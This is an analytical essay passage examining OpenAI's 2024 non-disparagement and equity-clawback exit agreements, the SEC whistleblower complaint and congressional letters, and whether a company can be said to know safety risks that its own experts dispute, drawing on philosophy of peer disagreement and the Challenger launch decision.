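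Departing employees agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone else "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause also protected the company's officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for true statements.

Former employees who signed the release also agreed to keep its terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people told someone else. In her first article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Piper wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. The secrecy clause covers the agreement's terms and does not mention its existence, but a former employee could hardly say she had promised not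 to criticize OpenAI without disclosing a term.

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover damages, its legal costs and the units. In return for these promises, departing employees kept the units they had already earned and received no extra payment.

Departing employees also had much less than 60 days to decide, because the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

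OpenAI also controlled whether holders could sell their units. Because it was a private company, they could normally do so only in tender offers, which are sales the company organizes or approves. Under the holding company's contract, its manager, OpenAI GP LLC, decided who could take part. Vox describes a former employee who refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them, perhaps for years.

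The contract also let OpenAI buy out former employees' units at fair market value at any time. It could remove a holder and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox describes this as a power over anyone the company dismissed. The contract's wording is narrower than that, but OpenAI could have tried to use it against a public critic.

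### Who signed, and what a signature shows

| Executive | Document signed | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Exit letter, 2024 | Sign a release within 60 days or lose vested units |
| Jason Kwon, general counsel according to the letter | Exit letter, 2024 | The same |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | General Release | Non-disparagement, secrecy, recovery of units after a breach |
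| Sam Altman, chief executive | Holding company's contract, April 10, 2023 | Cancellation of units without a release; control over who may sell |

Altman apologized on May 18, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that a provision about cancelling equity had been "in our previous exit docs" and should not have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. In a message to employees, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he added.

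Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know". They do, but a person can sign a document without reading it, or read it without understanding how his staff will use it.

Altman signed the holding company's contract three times on one signature page, in the name of the managing company and on behalf of the members. The rule about cancelling units is on page 51. Chief executives often sign long contracts because a lawyer has told them to, and Altman may never have read that page. If he did, he would have found a requirement to release claims, which he could have taken for an ordinary promise not to sue. The contract's published pages contain no non-disparagement clause.

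Whether Altman's signature contradicts him also depends on what he meant by "this". If he meant that staff were threatening people's equity in exit documents, it does not, because he had not signed those documents. If he meant that OpenAI could cancel vested units, he had approved that power in writing thirteen months earlier. Vox asked OpenAI about the apparent contradiction and got no answer. The signature proves that he authorized the power to cancel, but not that he remembered it or knew how staff were using it.

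Beth Barnes, who signed a release and went on to lead research at the nonprofit evaluator METR after leaving OpenAI, gives his explanation some support. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post about the agreements, she wrote that she was "pretty sure it never occurred to me" that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. If Barnes could miss this with her own money at stake, a busy executive could miss it too, although OpenAI may have worded her release differently.

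It is harder to believe that the others didn't know. Kwon signed as the company's top lawyer, and the 60-day demand is in plain English in a short letter. Yoon ran the department responsible for employees. Lightcap's name was on a standard form that contained both the ban on criticism and the threat to the units. He had many chances to read it, though people also stop reading forms they sign often.

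The letter is also slightly relevant to the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review, because OpenAI's lawyer had questioned whether Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Kwon still had that title on the 2024 exit letter, although the company may have been using an old template.

Under the rule of imputation, OpenAI knew about the threat to departing employees' equity regardless of what Altman had read, because the representatives who made the threat understood it and were doing their jobs. OpenAI also meets the strictest test, adoption, because its authorized officers had put the terms into binding contracts and its staff acted on them for years. By April 2024, if Kwon was right about the date, the company also knew that the terms were a problem. Altman similarly wrote that staff had been fixing the exit paperwork "over the past month or so". Vox says only that the email repeating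 the seven-day deadline was sent that spring, so OpenAI may still have been pressing people to sign after it noticed the problem.

OpenAI held its departing employees to a higher standard of awareness than Altman claimed for himself. Everyone who signed the General Release had to confirm that they had read it, understood its consequences and were "fully aware" of its binding effect.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

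Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing the release. He explained why in an online discussion started by simeon_c, a forum user who wanted to raise money to compensate him. "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he wrote. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

He estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, making it worth almost six times everything else they had.

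Kokotajlo described this as equity he "gave up", while OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested units. Both can be right, because someone who left in April had until at least May 31 to sign, and OpenAI promised not to cancel units on May 23, before his deadline had passed. But when he refused to sign, he could not have known that the company would back down.

Refusing did not free him to say everything he knew. He had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, and those remained in force.

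### What OpenAI released people from

Within a week of Altman's first apology, OpenAI went further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former employees on May 23 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

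If OpenAI never cancelled a unit, that is to its credit, but it is little evidence of how well the threat worked. Vox reports that most former employees gave in, and OpenAI had no need to cancel the units of those who signed.

The release left some doubts. Barnes pointed out that hers had come in an informal email, although the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wrote that the company had freed him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning it, so he said nothing in public until he had asked for and received permission. Others got broader letters, in which OpenAI wrote that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

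Vox also asked whether OpenAI would shut people out of tender offers. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The spokesperson addressed people who join competitors, but not people who refuse to sign the exit agreement.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on July 1 with a letter to the SEC's chairman, which The Washington Post (2024) obtained from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

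The whistleblowers relied mainly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that the rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that it covers private companies. The rule also forbids threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who contacts the agency, so OpenAI could not fully answer the complaint by showing that it had never cancelled an equity unit.

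KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations: non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reports to the SEC, and requirements that employees get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

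The General Release that Vox published supports only some of this. It states that nothing in it prevents an employee from filing charges with a government agency or giving an agency information, which is good evidence against the first two allegations. But departing employees also waived any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. It is arguable whether that waiver covers an SEC reward, because the SEC pays rewards from a government fund, not company money. The complaint also covered other contracts, including employment agreements, and OpenAI may have worded those more strictly. An employee with seven days and no lawyer could also have missed the exception in a dense paragraph about waiving claims.

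Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that the complaint asked the SEC to investigate both the agreements and "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". His phrase "may have been" leaves open whether there was any such misconduct.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy upheld employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Kohn told the *Post* that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or fine against OpenAI over the agreements since then.

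### Grassley's letter

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023 and how many employees had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. He wanted to know what those employees had wanted to disclose and whether OpenAI had let them. He set a deadline of August 15.

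Records of such requests could have been valuable evidence about safety. If an employee had asked to report a dangerous test result to the government, the request would show that OpenAI had heard about the result.

OpenAI responded publicly the same week. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a *Washington Post* report, quotes spokesperson Liz Bourgeois saying that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also voided provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity, "although it was never used". When the report appeared, OpenAI had not given Grassley's staff the documents they had requested. The law firm Orrick (2024) summarizes another letter that month, in which Senator Elizabeth Warren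 and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's hotline and employee handbook, among other things, and requested answers by August 22.

Grassley also cited an example of what employees said when they did speak, a July report in the *Post* that OpenAI had sped through safety tests of GPT-4o to meet its May release date. A company representative acknowledged that it had "squeezed" the testing into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but recognized that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". It told a group of senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the model's risks. OpenAI therefore largely conceded that the schedule was short but continued to dispute that the testing was inadequate.

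### What silence can show

The ban on criticism makes it harder to learn anything from the people who left quietly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people leave a company and 100 of them are worried about safety. If they are free to talk, 60 percent of the worried people speak out. If they have signed a non-disparagement clause, only 5 percent do. The other 100 people say nothing critical in either case.

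If everyone is free to speak, 60 of the 100 worried leavers do, while the other 40 stay silent along with all 100 unworried leavers. A worried leaver is then 40 percent as likely to stay silent as an unworried one. An outsider who picks one of the 140 silent people at random has about a 29 percent chance of picking someone who is worried, compared with 50 percent if he picks from all 200 leavers.

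If everyone has signed the clause, 95 of the worried people stay silent. A worried leaver is now 0.95 times as likely to stay silent as an unworried one, and about 49 percent of the 195 silent people are worried. The outsider has learned almost nothing, since he would have guessed 50 percent anyway.

The silence of OpenAI's former employees before May 2024 therefore does not show that they approved of the company, or that they were alarmed and kept from saying so. Even under the clause, a silent person in the example is very slightly less likely to be worried than one picked at random.

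The real rates of signing and release are unknown. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. It counted only five people who had publicly reported being released, and seven in total who had publicly said they were not subject to the terms. The estimate comes from an incomplete list of former staff, and at least four people on it had never signed or had already been released.

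Barnes doubted that the clause had much effect on her. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she couldn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision. She thought other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, especially confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person observed inside the company. AI companies can also make life harder for a critic's colleagues or become less willing to collaborate, and many researchers prefer to be seen as neutral experts. If she is right, fewer than 60 percent of worried former employees would speak, even when free of the clause. If only 20 percent would, a worried former employee would be 80 percent as likely to stay silent as an unworried one, so silence from people who left after OpenAI dropped the clause would still reveal little about whether they were worried.

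Some of those who criticized OpenAI that spring had avoided the agreement. Kokotajlo had refused it. The forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reports that Gretchen Krueger was not subject to it and that Cullen O'Keefe, who had also left, said the same of himself. Jan Leike published his thread as he was leaving, well before a 60-day deadline could have passed. This fits the view that the clause kept others quiet, but people who already intended to criticize the company also had the most reason not to sign.

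Sutskever wrote his friendly farewell in mid-May, while the old exit terms were still standard, so he may not have been free to write anything else. By August, when John Schulman praised the leadership's commitment to alignment, OpenAI had dropped the standard non-disparagement clause. Unless he had a separate mutual agreement, the contracts do not explain his praise.

### How common such terms are

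Companies with no dangerous technology also restrict what former employees can say, so OpenAI's threat to people's savings does not prove that it had something terrible to hide. Bloomberg describes non-disclosure agreements as standard at many technology companies. The *Post* reports that in December 2023 a San Francisco lawyer won a $27 million settlement for Google employees who said the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes an SEC case against the sneaker retailer Foot Locker. The agency said Foot Locker's agreements with 148 former employees violated the same whistleblower rule, and the company accepted a $148,000 penalty. The law firm notes that the SEC had often imposed larger penalties for similar violations in earlier years.

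These cases concern confidentiality and whistleblowing more than criticism, and there are too few of them to show what share of companies use non-disparagement clauses. A participant in the discussion about Kokotajlo said companies usually offer departing employees extra severance in return for signing something.

Threatening to claw back vested equity, as OpenAI did, is much less common. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox it was "egregious and unusual". The threat is good evidence that OpenAI went to unusual lengths to prevent criticism, but it doesn't show what that criticism would have been. Former employees might have complained about Altman's management, the company's commercial direction or their pay.

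The history of the terms also counts against the idea that OpenAI wrote them to conceal a safety problem in its recent models. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the ban on criticism back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory, and Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019, which was also before GPT-4 existed. OpenAI could have kept an old clause for a new reason, but its representative told a departing employee that the threat to equity was "true for everyone". If OpenAI had been covering up a particular test result, it might have pressed harder on people who had seen that result than on other departing employees.

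The contracts therefore prove that OpenAI knew it was threatening to take away departing employees' earned pay to keep them silent, and that by the spring of 2024 it knew this was hard to defend. They do not prove that anyone was kept from disclosing a finding that its models were unsafe. Since OpenAI released them from these terms, former employees have spoken about rushed tests and missing reviews, but none is known to have described such a finding from 2023 or 2024. Anyone who had seen one would still have been bound by the confidentiality agreement they signed when they joined, which OpenAI did not cancel.

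## Whether a company can know what its staff dispute

Even if OpenAI released everyone from their confidentiality agreements, its former employees would still disagree about whether its safety work was good enough. People do not usually say that someone knows something when well-informed colleagues honestly dispute it, and the same may be true of a company.

### The argument from expertise and the reply

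The best case that OpenAI knew rests on the people it hired to judge its safety work. Jan Leike ran alignment research, thought the company was not on course to solve its safety problems, and argued with its leaders for a long time before he resigned. Executives depend on specialists for this kind of judgment, just as they depend on accountants for tax. If the head of tax reports that the company has underpaid, the chief executive can't cite his own hunch that the figures were fine as proof that the company didn't know.

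OpenAI's defenders can reply that its specialists disagreed. John Schulman, who was due to take over Leike's work, praised the leadership's commitment to alignment. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team with Leike and left the same week, endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. If people with similar training and access honestly reach opposite conclusions, the company does not know which conclusion is right. The contrast with the tobacco and oil cases supports this reply, because the evidence from those companies points to broad agreement among their scientists.

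### What OpenAI's defenders believed

This reply works only if the defenders had a real view about safety and not just a wish to release products. Altman had set out such a view in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that releasing steadily more powerful systems would give people and institutions time to adapt and let the company learn from experience. Axios describes the strategy as getting the technology to many people so they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws.

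OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, traces the disagreement to different expectations about how AI will progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator it at first withheld for fear of misuse. But if AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people who expected a jump thought it harmed safety, while those who expected steady progress thought it taught useful lessons. Two colleagues could therefore agree on every fact about the launch and still disagree about whether it was careless.

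Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of using this post to rewrite its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was objecting to where the company put the burden of proof, and test results cannot settle where it belongs. The same inconclusive result will worry a researcher who thinks OpenAI must show that a model is safe and reassure a manager who thinks critics must show that it is dangerous.

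An episode inside the company later gave both sides some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that this experience supported gradual release. That conclusion is fair, but a cautious researcher could also point out that the company's tests had missed the failures and that it learned of them from a small internal trial.

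Some people at OpenAI agreed with parts of both sides. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who said he was worried about AGI, opposed the right-to-warn letter. In posts quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that whistleblower protections had to exist, but that this letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit, which could be dangerous. He added that the laboratories' leaders had supported employees who discussed AGI risk in public. Achiam was defending confidentiality, so his posts do not show that he thought OpenAI's testing was sufficient. Jacob Hilton, who had signed the letter, called the Preparedness Framework "well-drafted and thorough" but worried that the teams applying it might not get enough time. Both men conceded points to the other side, which makes it easier to believe that they were sincere.

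### Disagreement among researchers elsewhere

The dispute at OpenAI resembled one across the whole field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the fall of 2023, the same season that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and the average was between 14 and 19 percent. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

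They also disagreed about speed. About 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 38 percent preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current pace. Staff who wanted OpenAI to slow down and executives who did not could therefore both find many peers who agreed with them. However, 70 percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. That result is awkward for executives who refused computing power to their own alignment team, although the question was about society, not OpenAI.

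Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted responded, and two similar questions about when machines would outperform people produced forecasts almost seventy years apart.

More discussion does not necessarily bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics to examine their differences. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1 percent. After eight weeks, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

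The skeptics generally wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behavior, while the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Advocates of gradual release and researchers preparing for superintelligence differ in much the same way. But the study is a poor guide to how AI specialists divide, because nine of the skeptics were general forecasters, and because staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants.

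These results make it plausible that people at OpenAI honestly disagreed about the danger from future AI. They provide much less evidence about whether the company's precautions were sufficient. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could still think that nine days was too short to test GPT-4o.

### Whether product and safety staff were peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives an example in "Epistemology of Disagreement" (2007). Two friends with equally good records divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become less confident in their answers. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by citing their own calculation, since that may be wrong.

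Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that, as a general rule, a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as his own. Otherwise, Elga says, someone could decide that he was the better judge just by noting their disagreements and assuming that the peer was wrong in most of them. By this reasoning, an executive who had often heard Leike object could not conclude from the objections alone that Leike was an alarmist.

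Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20 percent chance OpenAI's safety measures would fail, and an equally well-placed specialist puts the chance at 80 percent. Under the equal weight rule, both should move to 50 percent. Neither would then know that the measures are inadequate, which is the result OpenAI's defenders want, but the executive could no longer be confident that they are adequate. Sincere disagreement is therefore a poor defense for a company that has told the public its systems are safe.

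In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight rule. He accepts it for two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, because the readings are all the evidence there is. In other disputes, he thinks it also matters what the original evidence supports. If one juror has reasoned well from the testimony and another badly, the first need not move halfway toward the second. Kelly also thinks two people with the same evidence can sometimes reasonably hold slightly different degrees of confidence.

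Whether OpenAI could have known through Leike that its measures were inadequate depends partly on whether Kelly or Elga is right about disagreement. Suppose Leike's judgment was true and the evidence supported it. On Kelly's view, he might still have known this after hearing Schulman disagree. The rule of imputation might then attribute his knowledge to OpenAI, although the rule suits plain facts better than expert judgments. On Elga's view, if Leike counted Schulman as a peer, he should have become less sure, and he would then have had no knowledge to attribute to OpenAI.

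Product staff were probably less well informed than Leike about how to control future systems. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 58 percent had never heard of scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's main methods, or knew only the name. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Industry staff agreed more than safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 3.57 and 1.57 respectively on a five-point scale.

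The survey was not about OpenAI, and it included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. Unfamiliarity may not be why the others are calm, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning, so they too lacked some relevant expertise.

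At OpenAI, product staff presumably knew more about how customers misused current models, and alignment researchers knew more about how future models might fail. The two groups may not have shared all of this with each other. Achiam warned that product staff would keep safety colleagues out of sensitive meetings if they expected those colleagues to criticize a launch afterward. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that her colleagues sought her ethical advice before launches even though she might delay a launch.

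Counting contented employees is therefore not enough to defend OpenAI. Schulman's disagreement with Leike is important because Schulman worked on alignment, while a product manager's opinion about superintelligence adds little. Elga notes that agreement among many peers also counts for less if they did not reach their views independently. If eighty employees took their view of the risk from the same few executives, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the executives' own opinions.

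Elga argues that his rule would not force people to give up every controversial opinion. In messy disputes, he thinks, people usually disagree about so many connected questions that they have no neutral way to establish that they are peers. Field's results fit this, because opinions about whether AI will have its own goals, whether people can switch it off and whether its risks are exaggerated tended to go together. So each side at OpenAI could reasonably have kept its view, but this would have given the executives no independent reason to think they were right.

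### Money and motivated reasoning

Both sides also had financial interests that could bias their judgment. CNBC, as quoted by Zvi, described employees who worried about their OpenAI shares because most of their wealth was tied up in them. In at least two share sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million. An employee who left because she thought the company was reckless could therefore lose the chance to sell most of her shares. Altman had financial interests in OpenAI's business partners. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers pointed to Altman's stakes in the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras, and Helion.

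Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman it was unsurprising that AI companies concluded humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". His explanation does not require anyone to lie. A manager who wants to meet a launch date may honestly be persuaded by a short test that he would have questioned if a competitor had run it.

OpenAI's critics had incentives too. Leike, Sutskever and Murati all moved to competitors that could benefit if customers and recruits came to distrust OpenAI. Safety researchers' careers also depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously. Goldman reports that prominent skeptics, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped. They pointed out that the researchers who promoted that focus were often funded by organizations tied to effective altruism, a movement very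 concerned with such risks. LeCun was Meta's chief scientist, so he had a stake in the argument as well.

Statements made against a person's own interest deserve the most weight. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to criticize OpenAI. Schulman praised its leaders as he left for a competitor, though he risked much less by doing so. Even these two disagreed, so financial interest does not explain the whole dispute.

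### How a vote can contradict itself

Even if everyone's opinion were known and sincere, it might be unclear what OpenAI as a whole believed. Suppose its staff consists of three groups of equal size, and each person votes on two premises and the conclusion that follows from them.

| Group | The risk is serious | Current measures would not contain it | The risk is serious and current measures would not contain it |
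|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers who build safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Product managers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The engineers think the danger is real but trust their safeguards. The product managers doubt the danger but admit that the safeguards would fail if it were real. The remaining third of the staff think the danger is real and the safeguards would fail. Each person's views are consistent, yet two-thirds accept each premise and two-thirds reject the conclusion that both are true. List and Pettit describe this kind of contradiction, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

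If the staff vote on each premise and the company draws its conclusion from the results, it believes that its safety work is inadequate, but if they vote only on the conclusion, it believes the opposite. A critic could truthfully report that most staff thought the risk was serious and most thought the measures were too weak, while a spokesperson could truthfully report that most did not think OpenAI faced a serious risk it could not contain.

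OpenAI did not hold staff votes to settle questions its staff disputed. Its December 2023 Preparedness Framework was closer to having staff vote on the premises behind a decision, because a fixed rule linked their ratings to releases. But the chief executive could bypass the advisory group, so the company's official conclusion could still depend on one person.

Grace and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Fifty-four percent of respondents called aligning advanced AI very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. These answers are consistent, since a problem can be important and still be better left for later, but they would support very different headlines.

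The contradiction disappears if people give probabilities instead of voting yes or no. Suppose each "yes" in the first two columns means 90 percent confidence, each "no" means 10 percent, and each group treats the two premises as independent. The alignment researchers then give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The other groups each give it 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. On average, the staff put each premise at about 63 percent and the conclusion at 33 percent, which is consistent. A company that sees a one-in-three chance that its measures would not contain a serious risk does not know that they are inadequate, but it has a strong reason to find out.

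### Three claims about what OpenAI knew

"OpenAI knew" can mean that the company knew its safety measures were inadequate, that it knew its specialists thought so, or that it knew it could not tell whether they were adequate. Sincere disagreement is a good objection only to the first claim. If qualified people who had seen similar evidence still disagreed about whether the measures were adequate, the company may not have had good enough grounds to know they weren't, even if the critics later proved right.

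According to Leike, the executives knew what he thought, and Schulman's different opinion does not change that. But Leike was speaking for himself and perhaps his team, so his account does not show that OpenAI's specialists generally agreed with him.

The company also admitted considerable uncertainty. Altman and Brockman wrote in their May 2024 reply to Leike, "We know we can't imagine every possible future scenario", and argued that OpenAI therefore needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. The following year, OpenAI wrote of its approach to safety, "We don't even have all the questions." Both statements are mainly about the path to AGI, not the products OpenAI was already selling. Helen Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test models for safety, which applied to existing models too, but she was describing her own view as a director.

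### The duty to investigate

A company has a reason to investigate before it continues if it knows that its specialists are alarmed, or knows that it cannot tell whether they are right. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to judge extreme risks in public, argues that when the possible harm is great enough, people should take a warning seriously on relatively little evidence, even if some experts disagree.

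The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied warnings of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that hot gas had leaked past a seal even at 75 degrees. Thiokol's managers conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

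Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk acceptable. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had repeatedly found damage to the seals, analyzed it and decided that the shuttle could still fly, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". On her account, Thiokol's managers knew that their own specialists opposed the launch, though they did not know that the seals would fail.

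They also had data that could have made the danger much clearer. The engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without seal damage, it found damage on all four flights launched below 65 degrees and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The dispute that evening was sincere, but plotting every flight on one chart could have largely settled it.

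OpenAI could similarly have looked for evidence to help settle its own dispute, for example by giving testers more time or asking outsiders to repeat a disputed test. It could also have surveyed its specialists in a more structured way, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. This helps remove disagreements that come only from misread definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts. After three rounds, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities within five years above 10 percent, even with practical safeguards in place. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI's leaders held a similar exercise in 2023. It would have shown them how many of Leike's fellow specialists agreed with him, though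 it would not have proved him right.

The burden of proof was also an issue at Thiokol. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, told the commission that managers had wanted proof that it was unsafe to launch, whereas engineers normally had to show that it was safe. Brundage made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 post. When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, where the burden of proof lies largely determines whether the launch goes ahead.

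The comparison is limited because Thiokol's engineers warned about a particular part at a particular temperature on a particular morning, while Leike was worried about preparations for systems that did not yet exist. No OpenAI researcher is publicly known to have warned in 2023 or 2024 that a specific release would cause a disaster. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a reason to investigate Leike's concerns, but not the same reason to cancel a launch overnight.

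### The duty to disclose

The senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Directors are in a similar position if executives settle a dispute among specialists and report only the result. The kind of monitoring that *Marchand v. Barnhill* requires of directors works badly if serious dissent never reaches them. OpenAI's executives therefore had good reason to tell the board about Leike's objections, even if they were sure he was wrong.

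The public has a weaker claim to hear about internal disagreement. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* was another investors' suit against the medicine supplier in Judge Moore's case. In its 2015 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a sincere opinion can mislead. A company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it never consulted a lawyer, or if it knows that the government takes the opposite view. But it need not reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

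That decision concerned documents that companies file when they offer securities to the public, so it did not govern OpenAI's general statements about safety in 2023 and 2024, but its standard of candor fits the dispute well. Leike was the head of alignment, not a junior employee, and an outsider who heard OpenAI express confidence in its preparations for advanced AI would have wanted to know that he disagreed. His objections became public on May 17, 2024, but OpenAI's leaders had known about them before then.
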